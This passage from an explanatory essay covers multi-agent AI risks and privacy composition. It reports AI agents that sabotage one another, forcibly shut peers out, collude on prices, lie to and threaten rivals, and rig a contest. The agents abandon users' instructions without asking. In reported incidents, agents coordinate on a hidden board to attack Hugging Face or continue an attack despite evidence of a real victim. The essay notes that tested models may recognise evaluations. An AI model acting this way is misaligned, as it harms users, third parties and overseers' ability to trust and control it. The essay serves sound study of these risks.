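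*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites the corrigibility theorem in discussing a cyberattack by a group of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and one gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. The attack is weak evidence for the theorem, which concerns agents that behave well alone. Anderson notes that these agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task.

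## Experiments with many copies of one AI model

Theorems can show that agents which each pass an individual check may fail as a group, but not how often today's agents do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company put several instances of one Claude model into a shared codebase, market or queue. The models come from three lines, Sonnet, Opus and the more powerful Mythos, and a higher number means a newer version.

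### Instances that make the same choice

In one experiment, 30 instances of the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. The instances had to name their *branches* (separate lines of work within the shared code), and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Thirty human programmers who had not spoken to each other would probably not agree so closely.

Instances also made similar choices when given freer tasks. When Anthropic asked instances to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, each instance was asked to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Instances with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they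 could have warned each other about problems.

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, harness and underlying model. When all three are the same or nearly the same, agents tend to act alike even with a huge range of options.

The same tendency that produces duplicate branch names can do more serious harm. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which cut their total rewards.

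### When failures share a cause

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents that run on similar models fail on the same inputs (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*).

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company runs 100 instances of a model, and each fails at its task 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k instances fail together is

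C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of 100. Adding up the results for k = 10 to k = 100 gives the probability that ten or more fail together, about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose that a single cause, such as a confusing phrase in a document that all of them read, accounts for every failure and always affects all 100. Ten or more then fail together 1 time in 100, about 130,000 times as often.

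Real cases will usually lie in between. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a tenth of each instance's failures come from a shared cause and the rest are independent.

| Source of the failures | Average number failing | Chance that none fail | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 37% | 8 in 100 million |
| One tenth from a shared cause | 1 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
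| All from one shared cause | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

Even a small shared part therefore accounts for most of the risk of a large joint failure. A single instance has a 1% error rate in every row, so a developer who tests one instance on a thousand varied inputs will find about ten failures in each case and cannot tell which row applies. Giving the same input to many instances and counting how many fail together would reveal some shared causes, and this test takes few resources.

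An experiment with many copies of one model would not reveal a cause of misbehavior that appears only after deployment. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, worries about environments that many agents share, such as an AI company's code repository. Something in the repository could make every agent that reads it misbehave in the same way. A monitor that runs on the same model might have the same weakness, so Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family.

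### A flooded job queue

Agents that act alike can also exhaust a shared resource while each does its job. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that each tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to ask more often, because an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a job through if the others ask constantly. When all of them ask more often, no agent's share grows and the requests themselves use up the bandwidth. In San Francisco, the robotaxis overloaded the remote staff even though each car followed a fixed rule for asking, but here the agents also had an incentive to raise their own rates.

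Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for the queue, but adds that this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. A limit the queue enforces on each agent would not depend on either, though someone would have to foresee the need for it.

### Sellers that stop competing

In another experiment the agents coordinated too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a *Bertrand game*, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. In economic theory, if the game lasts one round and buyers always choose the cheapest seller, competition pushes the price down to about the wholesale price, even with only two sellers.

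When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public board where they listed their prices.

An invented example shows why a public board is enough for sellers to keep prices high. Four sellers each pay 10 per item and charge 15, and 100 buyers split evenly among them, so each seller sells 25 items and earns 125 a round. If one seller cuts its price to 14, it gets all 100 buyers and earns 400 in that round. But if the others see the cut and lower their prices to 10, nobody earns anything from then on. After three more rounds, the seller that made the cut has still earned only 400, when it would have earned 500 by staying at 15. A seller that looks a few rounds ahead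 can work this out without exchanging messages, so banning private channels would not restore competition.

Like the warehouse corridor example, this is an uncovered outcome. The buyers paid more, but every agent followed its instructions, and none of those instructions mentioned buyers. The experiment is weaker evidence about copies in particular, because any patient seller has the same incentive to match prices, whether or not its competitors run on the same model, and Anthropic does not report a comparison with groups of different models.

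### Three instructions for one codebase

Anthropic based a further experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of one model had to translate the server side of the same application from Python, each into a different target language. None knew at the start that the others existed. The instances had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

No result could satisfy all three instructions. Each made sense if nobody else was rewriting the program, but two other instances were rewriting it too. Telephone exchanges had the same kind of problem when call waiting and call forwarding both applied to the same call. But an exchange follows fixed rules, whereas these agents could notice the contradiction and decide what to do about it.

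Instances of every model soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction, and they sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic classified an episode's ending as "force" if one instance shut the others out, "passivity" if all but one gave up, and "truce" if all of them agreed on a solution.

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. Dozens were still unresolved when the time ran out.
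- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most episodes reached a settlement within two hours. Some of the Mythos Preview episodes ended by force at first, but the instances later reversed this and agreed on a truce.
- With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which is about 118 of the 120. Here too, some truces came only after one instance had shut the others out.

In many of the truces, the instances cleaned up the damage, explained the conflicting instructions in notes to each other and asked for a person to decide.

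### Whether newer models solve the problem

An obvious objection to these experiments is that they mostly show the faults of older models. According to a LessWrong post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the main finding is that Mythos 5 coordinates much better than its predecessors. The post leaves open whether this ability emerged on its own or Anthropic trained the model to cooperate.

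The computer game experiment partly supports the reply. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build an open-world fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent stayed almost entirely within its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

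The 98% figure for truces is also less reassuring than it looks, because Mythos-class models often shut the others out before they made peace. On a company's live system, this could cause damage before any truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative, and that it can take forceful action sooner.

A truce may also fail to give the users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest and write the program in whichever language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions without asking the users. The contest may have been a sensible way to end the conflict, but none of the three users had agreed to it.

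New training does not always make models more cooperative, and training that protects a model from exploitation can apparently make it treat other agents worse. Anderson points to Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. In it, some Claude models lied to rivals, threatened them and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which did not have that training.

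### Contact between agents that were supposed to work alone

In the experiments so far, Anthropic placed the agents together on purpose. Two incidents in July 2026 involved agents whose testers wanted them to work separately. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents made contact on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

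Both incidents happened under unusual conditions, so neither gives a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but no resulting real-world harm. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

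OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many of the agents at OpenAI were therefore also stuck for the same reason at the same time, and the calculation for 100 instances shows the danger of this kind of shared cause. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

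METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident. They found that the group achieved things its members could not have achieved alone. In some cases an agent ran an experiment that might make it fail its own task, because the result would help the others. A test of what one isolated agent can do would not have measured this. But the agents that made contact were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts.

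In October, AISI published a further investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It examines the most serious episode, an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but does not cover the contact between agents. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16, even though, when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers also found such gaps between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested.

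The investigation suggests that an instance's answers to questions are a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task, so a developer may not be able to check a group of instances by questioning each one. Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these simulations. The team thinks this may partly be because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its alignment. The same effect could make newer models look more peaceful in other simulations, including those with several agents. METR is also due to review the AISI incident independently.

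### Testing whole groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and co-authors, had warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", a passage Anderson quotes. If that is right, testing agents individually cannot be enough. The report distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and Anthropic's experiments contain an example of each: the flooded queue, the fight over the codebase and the matched prices.

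Another of Anthropic's experiments provides the clearest measurement of the gap between one agent and a group. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but some agents also had facts of their own that, put together, showed that the other was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, and the experiment ran for 400 episodes with each model.

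A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right majority in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss. Those groups did worse than chance because their agents tended to agree on what they all already knew and overlook what only one of them knew. A developer who tested only single agents would have had no reason to expect these failures.

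Making agents trust each other more would not be a general fix, because it would help an agent listen to a lone colleague with the decisive fact but would also help a colleague who lies. In a related experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic therefore looks to institutions such as reputation and peer review, which people use to decide whom to believe, and notes that agents have no equivalent yet.

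Reid and colleagues put the case for group tests in a sentence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They recommend four stages:

1. simple simulations that look for early signs of trouble;
2. tests of the whole system in a realistic but isolated environment;
3. a small trial in real use, with extra human supervision;
4. full deployment with monitoring.

A simulation should include every agent, its tools and the communication channels between agents. Testers can then cut off communication, add a faulty agent, or vary the number of agents to look for tipping points. In the invented robotaxi example, the queue for remote staff became unmanageable above 210 cars. Testers could have found this threshold before a power cut exposed it by gradually adding cars to a simulation.

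The Gradient Institute's team acknowledges that such tests can miss problems. A simulation leaves things out, and agents may behave differently after a long shared history than they do in a short trial. Extra supervision can also hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave. The team limits its advice to agents controlled by one organisation. When agents from several companies meet, as the robots do in a shared loading bay, there may be no one able to assemble the whole group for a test.

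Few developers publish group tests, even of their own models. Anderson found only two kinds in the reports companies release with new models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capability for Claude Opus 5.

Group capability is hard to measure fairly. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and freedom to choose where to look. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned to its own part of the code, found 21, but they processed only about a quarter as much text and could search only the core directories. About half of the group's flaws were outside those directories, and within the core directories the two methods performed about equally for the same amount of text. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found.

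All of Anthropic's experiments used its own models, usually with identical instructions. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and "won't all be Claudes", but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Agents from different companies might choose different branch names but be worse at arranging a truce, since an instance of Mythos 5 may predict another instance more easily than it predicts a competitor's model. Agents from different makers may also fail together. The data centres in Virginia had no common control system, but they disconnected from the grid together because they followed similar rules.

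## Requests split into parts that each look harmless

Instances can also cause harm together without interacting, if someone combines their outputs. Suppose a clinic uses two instances of an AI model to publish data. One releases a table for medical researchers, with a booking number, an age group and a diagnosis in each row but no names. The other releases a list of booking numbers and appointment times, so that patients can see when the clinic is busy. Someone who knows that a colleague had an appointment at 10:40 a.m. on Tuesday can find the booking number in the list and then read the colleague's diagnosis in the table.

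Both instances followed an instruction to publish no names, so the leak is an uncovered outcome. A check that examines one release at a time must treat the table the same way whether or not the list exists. It can therefore prevent the leak only by always blocking the table or always blocking the list, and either rule also stops a release that would have been harmless alone. A ban on one capability has the same drawback when only a combination of capabilities is dangerous.

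A check that remembers earlier releases could approve the table and then refuse the list, but Dwork and Roth explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) why this does not work in general. Their example is two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each answer is a total over many people, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. An auditor could watch for such pairs and refuse the second question, but this has two problems.

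A refusal may itself reveal information. Suppose someone asks how many of two patients have a certain condition, and the auditor refuses whenever the answer would settle a patient's status. The auditor can answer "one" but must refuse if the true number is none or two. A refusal therefore reveals that both patients have the same status, so anyone who knows one patient's status can infer the other's. Working out what a set of questions reveals can also take too much computation. If the questions can be complex enough, there may be no procedure for working this out, even for a pair of questions. The auditor also doesn't know what other organisations have published.

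### A privacy loss that adds up

For disclosure of personal data, there is a way to prove a limit on the total. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects people by adding random noise to answers. Let x and x′ be any two data sets that differ in one person's data, and let M be a randomised procedure that produces an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

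P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's data can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 0, the answers would not depend on the data at all.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. If the number rises by one on the day an employee takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess the reason for the appointment. The usual method of publishing such a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which hides a change of one. That much noise would make the count useless in a small company but would hardly matter in national statistics.

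Now suppose k procedures answer questions about the same people, with independent noise and privacy losses ε₁ to εₖ. The probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so the *basic composition* rule takes two lines to prove:

P[all answers, given x] / P[all answers, given x′] = the product of the k separate ratios

≤ e^ε₁ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ)

The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the separate losses, even if the procedures belong to different organisations that do not know of each other. This rule makes possible a *shared budget*, a limit on the total that several systems may spend, use, disclose or risk. Steinke points out that someone has to decide how to divide a privacy budget, because a larger share makes one analysis more accurate and leaves less for the rest.

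By this rule, 100 answers with ε = 0.1 have a total loss of up to 10. That is a very weak guarantee, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Steinke shows that a series of answers can reach the full total, but extremely rarely. In the proof's example, the noise in all 100 answers would have to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

A relaxed definition ignores such rare cases. It adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the first formula, and δ is roughly the probability that the limit fails. Dwork and two colleagues proved an *advanced composition* rule for this version in 2010. For k answers that each have a loss of ε, the total is at most

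kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80, for a total of about 5.9. The factor e^ε, calculated with the total ε, falls from 22,000 to about 350. The table compares the two rules for other numbers of answers, with the same ε and δ for each answer.

| Answers | Total by the basic rule | Total by the advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
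| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

The advanced rule gives a lower total only when there are at least 29 answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) later gave the best possible rule, which brings the total for the 100 answers below 4.4. No rule stops the total from growing. Dwork and Roth point out that too many answers that are too accurate eventually destroy privacy, whatever the technique.

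Their example of a person called Bob shows how restrictive a lifetime limit would be. Bob's data is in 10,000 databases that do not coordinate, and his total privacy loss must stay below 1 with near certainty. Each database can then have an ε of only about 1/800. At that level, a single count needs noise with a standard deviation of more than 1,100 people, so a small hospital could publish almost nothing useful.

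### Anonymised releases that fail together

Older methods of anonymising data have no rule for how much several releases reveal in total. One of them, *k-anonymity*, requires each row of a published table to look the same as at least k − 1 others, apart from the sensitive entry. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hospitals that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Alice matches four rows in one table and six in the other, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has it.

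The team tested this attack on two sets of census data. From each set they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. They treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one data set and about 60% in the other. In the second data set, the comparison narrowed the occupation to at most four possibilities for about 95% of the shared people.

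These figures assume that the attacker can always tell which group a person is in, which not every method allows. Larger groups also reduced the exposure. But a stricter variant that requires a varied mix of secrets in every group still failed, because two varied groups may have only one secret in common. Ganta and colleagues add that the designers of these methods did not intend them for people who appear in several independent releases. With differential privacy, by contrast, the second hospital's release adds at most its own ε, whatever the first hospital has published.

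### How modest limits became a large total at Apple

The composition rules give a total, but someone still has to keep it small. In 2016, Apple announced that its devices would add noise to some usage data before sending it to the company. Apple did not publish its values of ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by analysing the software on a Mac (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

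Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, within the range that researchers typically used, but a device could send several items a day.

| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links that open a page inside an app | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | 14 | 16 |

The software renewed this allowance every day and carried over whatever a person had not used. After 30 days, the permitted total was 480. The advanced rule does not help with losses this large, because at ε = 1 its first term alone is more than the basic total.

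The figure of 16 is the maximum the settings allowed, and most people would have lost less. Macs did not yet collect the links, so their maximum was 6 a day. An iPhone version with slightly different settings allowed 14. The test version of the next iPhone system then raised the daily limit by at least 29. Tang and colleagues objected that Apple could make such changes without telling anyone.

Apple has since published some limits. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for lookup hints and for word suggestions, with at most two contributions a day. If the 4 applies to each contribution, the basic rule gives up to 8 a day for each feature. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains that the guarantee covers a single event, such as typing one emoji, so it doesn't limit what Apple can learn about a person from a year of typing.

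Apple also sends the data without identifiers and does not store internet addresses, which should make it hard to add up one person's contributions. These measures may protect people well in practice, but they depend on how Apple handles the data, and the proof does not cover them. A later post from Apple describes using differential privacy to find popular requests for AI-generated emoji, but gives neither an ε nor a daily total.

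### Tracking the total across organisations

Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan had proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" to make such figures visible. For several years the closest thing to it was a blog post that Damien Desfontaines started in 2021 and maintained alone, according to *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). The open-source project OpenDP and its partners then announced a registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office, among others, have reported their own systems to it, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public*. The US standards agency NIST has proposed hosting the registry, and a timeline by NIST's Howarth put the launch at about August 2026.

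A registry lets outsiders compare values of ε, but it does not add up what several organisations disclose about one person, and it cannot block a release when the total is too high.

A draft web standard does enforce a cumulative limit, though only for one kind of data. Advertisers want to know whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. Under the Attribution API, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is developing with the major browser makers, the browser keeps this information on the user's device and advertisers receive only noisy totals. The original design gave each advertiser a separate privacy budget on every device for each period, such as a week.

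*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even if the advertisers do not conspire. One reason is that advertisers' results influence which advertisements people see next. A shoe shop's data may therefore reflect what a hat shop learned about the same person, and the shoe shop's budget does not account for this. Earlier proofs considered one advertiser alone or assumed that the data never changed. They were correct for those models, but the models' assumptions break when there are other advertisers.

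The other reason is the shared limit on the total for all advertisers, which the designers added in case advertisers did conspire. Suppose many advertisers ask a second question only if the answer to their first is high. The shared limit then runs out more often when the true value is high, so a newcomer may be able to infer something about that value from what happens to its own question. The limit leaks information in the same way as the auditor's refusals. In the worst case, the excess loss from either cause grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

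Both results are consistent with the basic composition rule, which limits what all the advertisers learn together. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore base the guarantee on one budget for the whole device, so anything advertisers learn through each other counts towards the total. But a single attacker could then use up the shared budget. In the paper's worked example, the device's total is 4 and each web domain can use 0.5, so an attacker could send a visitor through eight of its own domains and leave honest advertisers with empty reports for the rest of the period.

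To prevent this, the team's software limits how much of the total each site can use and how many new domains a single click can involve. The W3C draft, which was under wide review in August 2026, has adopted this design and now also describes the weakness of separate budgets. But the total covers only the data that passes through one interface on one device, so it excludes a shop's own customer records.

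### Judging a whole task

People can divide a task the same way they divide a set of questions. Anderson recounts that a hacking group divided the work among instances of Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Ordinary fraud can also be divided this way, as in the fraudulent invoice payment that three agents could make only together. Each step is routine, and an agent asked to do one step can't tell from the request whether the supplier exists.

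To judge the whole task, a monitor must first identify which requests belong together. This is hard because one person can have several accounts, and one company account may serve thousands of employees. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for standard identifiers for AI agents, but these would help only if people could not easily obtain many of them. Web domains present the same problem, since one attacker can own many.

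The monitor also needs a memory that lasts as long as the task. If someone spreads the work over six weeks and the monitor keeps nothing between sessions, it will never check all the parts together. The provider would have to keep records for months, including those of customers who want their data deleted.

Even a complete record of the requests made to one provider doesn't include those sent to another. To see all the parts, providers would have to compare their customers' requests, but they are competitors and many of those requests are confidential. Telephone companies faced a similar obstacle when they kept the details of their features secret from each other. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, there may be no provider with a record of their requests.

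Such monitoring reduces privacy. A record of everything a person has asked over a year reveals far more than any single request, and pooling several providers' records would expose people in much the same way as the two hospitals' tables exposed Alice. Differential privacy cannot solve this, because it is designed to hide any one person's contribution, while the monitor has to find the one person who is planning a fraud.

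Judging requests together also produces more false alarms. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 innocent requests, and a check wrongly flags one request in a million. The chance of a false alarm for that customer is 0.1%. If the check instead examines all 499,500 pairs of those requests, with the same error rate per pair and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%. To bring that chance back to 0.1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 500 million pairs. Checking groups of three would require a far lower rate.

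A less intrusive option is for the agents that hold the information to consult each other before they answer. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes experiments in which several AI agents each held part of the data about a person, and no single agent's answer gave away the secret. In one defence, each agent considered on its own what the questioner might be trying to work out, which reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for innocent questions. When the agents instead agreed on their answers, they limited leaks with a smaller loss of usefulness. This method requires that the agents can talk to each other and have a reason to cooperate, which may not be true of agents from rival companies.

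Providers can also screen each request more strictly instead of linking requests together. Anderson mentions recent classifiers that try to block every request in the highest-risk domains. This approach doesn't require a record of earlier requests, but it also blocks legitimate research in those domains and doesn't cover any others.

### Why harm from tasks has no unit like ε

Privacy losses can be added because ε always measures the same thing. Dwork and Roth explain this by imagining a world of humans and ghosts who behave identically, except that only humans have records in databases. ε limits how well an observer can tell whether a particular person is a human or a ghost. A database with one fact about each person and a database of full medical histories both provide evidence about this question, so their losses are comparable.

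Differential privacy's definition of loss is precise partly because it excludes many harms. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance may become more expensive, but this does not count as a loss because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

Researchers can extend such measures to AI agents as long as the harm is disclosure. For a chain of agents that each hold private data, *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines the total leak as the amount of information about all of that data that someone can infer from the final output. A similar measure for tasks would have to compare what happens with the AI's help to what happens without it. But the same help may make a great difference to a beginner and none to an expert, whereas ε holds regardless of what an observer already knows.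 People also disagree about how to weigh a stolen document against a power cut.

Scoring each step and adding up the scores would not distinguish the invoice fraud from routine work either. Suppose each step scores one point and the monitor intervenes at three points. A clerk who approves three genuine invoices would also trigger it. If routine steps score nothing, the fraud also scores nothing, because each of its steps looks routine. A list of dangerous combinations, like the one Spera proposes for capabilities, would have the same problem, because the same three steps are harmless whenever the supplier is real.

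Data holders can also reduce ε by adding noise, because a slightly wrong statistic is often still useful. Most tasks have no equivalent. A provider could insert random errors into a program or a payment instruction to make it less useful to a criminal, but honest customers who ask for the same thing would also receive the errors.

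## A team of AI agents that overspent a shared limit

Some limits, such as 20 commands for a team of AI agents, are much easier to measure than harm. But the team can still go far over the limit, even when each agent has a good reason for every command it runs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions researchers who spent their budgets alarmingly fast and a student who accidentally used up an entire course's AI allowance.

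### Twenty commands for three agents

Heng (2026) studied this problem in *Global Coherence* using TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of AI agents. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) split the work between three roles with different permissions. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's results, then passes or fails the work.

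In Heng's experiment, all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each team was allowed 20 commands in total. Heng compared three arrangements, running each five times on a task about working within a budget.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 (median 70) |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |

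Ordinary teams used about three times their allowance. When the harness enforced the limit, it rejected between 1 and 32 further attempts per run. Teams under the enforced limit scored 0.874 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams, so the ordinary teams' extra 40 or 50 commands apparently achieved little.

Each arrangement was run only five times, which is a very small sample. If enforcement made no difference, a split as extreme as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance once in 252 experiments, and one as extreme as 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 once in 42. If the live count made no difference, a split as extreme as 5 of 5 against 4 of 5 would occur half the time, so the experiment does not establish that the live count kept any team within the limit. It probably did reduce how far teams went over. The zero for enforcement does not depend on the sample size, because the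 harness refuses the 21st command.

Heng, the paper's only author, works at a company called Tote AI. The paper argues for harnesses of this kind, but Heng fixed the design of each set of runs before scoring it.

Heng also reports an earlier attempt that failed. In 27 runs, a budget guard made no difference because it counted entries in a record whose length the task already limited. The teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands, which the guard did not count and so could not limit.

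### Why separate checks cannot protect a total

Heng proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. For example, two agents, A and B, might share a limit of 10 and have spent nothing so far.

1. A wants to spend 6. Its own total would be 6, which is at most 10, so its check passes.
2. B starts from the same state and also wants to spend 6. Its check passes for the same reason.
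3. Both spend, and the total is 12.

The same argument works for any limit L of at least 1. Each agent's own check allows it to spend L, so two agents can together spend 2L. Adding more agents does not help, because the extra agents may spend nothing while the first two still exceed the limit.

If each agent's specification is "spend at most 10", the overspending is an uncovered outcome, because both agents met their specifications. Stricter individual limits would prevent it. If A's check stops its spending at a and B's check stops its spending at b, the total can reach a + b, so the checks protect the shared limit exactly when a + b is at most 10. Someone has to choose a and b together before the agents start.

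Agents that can read the shared total can still overspend if reading and spending are separate steps. Both agents can read "0 spent" at the same moment and then each spend 6.

### Which rules need coordination

Database designers face the same question when they keep copies of one database in several places. They want people to be able to change any copy without waiting for the others, and software merges the copies later. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a condition, called *invariant confluence*, under which this is safe.

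Suppose two copies start from the same state, which satisfies an invariant, and change separately to states that also satisfy it. The invariant is confluent for a given set of actions if merging two states reached this way through those actions always produces a state that satisfies it. With the budget, merging means adding up what both agents spent. The states "A spent 6" and "B spent 6" are each within the limit, but merging them gives a total of 12, which exceeds it, so the limit is not confluent.

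If the condition holds, no agent has to wait, because every merged result is valid. If it fails, there are two sequences of events that are each valid but break the rule when merged. An agent that acts without communicating cannot know whether the other sequence is under way, so it must sometimes wait, refuse a harmless action, or risk breaking the rule.

The first two rows below come from Bailis and colleagues' payroll database example. The other rows apply the same test to teams of agents.

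| Rule | What the agents do | Coordination needed? |
|---|---|---|
| User numbers are unique | Remove users | No, because removals create no duplicates |
| At least one user exists | Remove users | Yes, because two agents may each remove one of the last two |
| Branch names are unique | Choose any name | Yes, because two agents may choose the same name |
| Branch names are unique | Choose a name that includes the agent's own number | No |
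| No single command costs more than 3 | Run commands | No |
| The total spent is at most 10 | Spend | Yes |
| The total spent is at most 10 | Receive refunds | No |

Whether agents need to coordinate depends on both the rule and the actions they can take. The 18 Claude instances that all named their branch "mvp-game-loop" could have avoided the clash without exchanging messages if each had added its own number to the name. Changing the permitted actions like this is often easier than making agents consult each other. There is no similarly easy change when agents spend from a common total, so designers have to choose between a ledger and escrow.

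### A ledger that checks each payment

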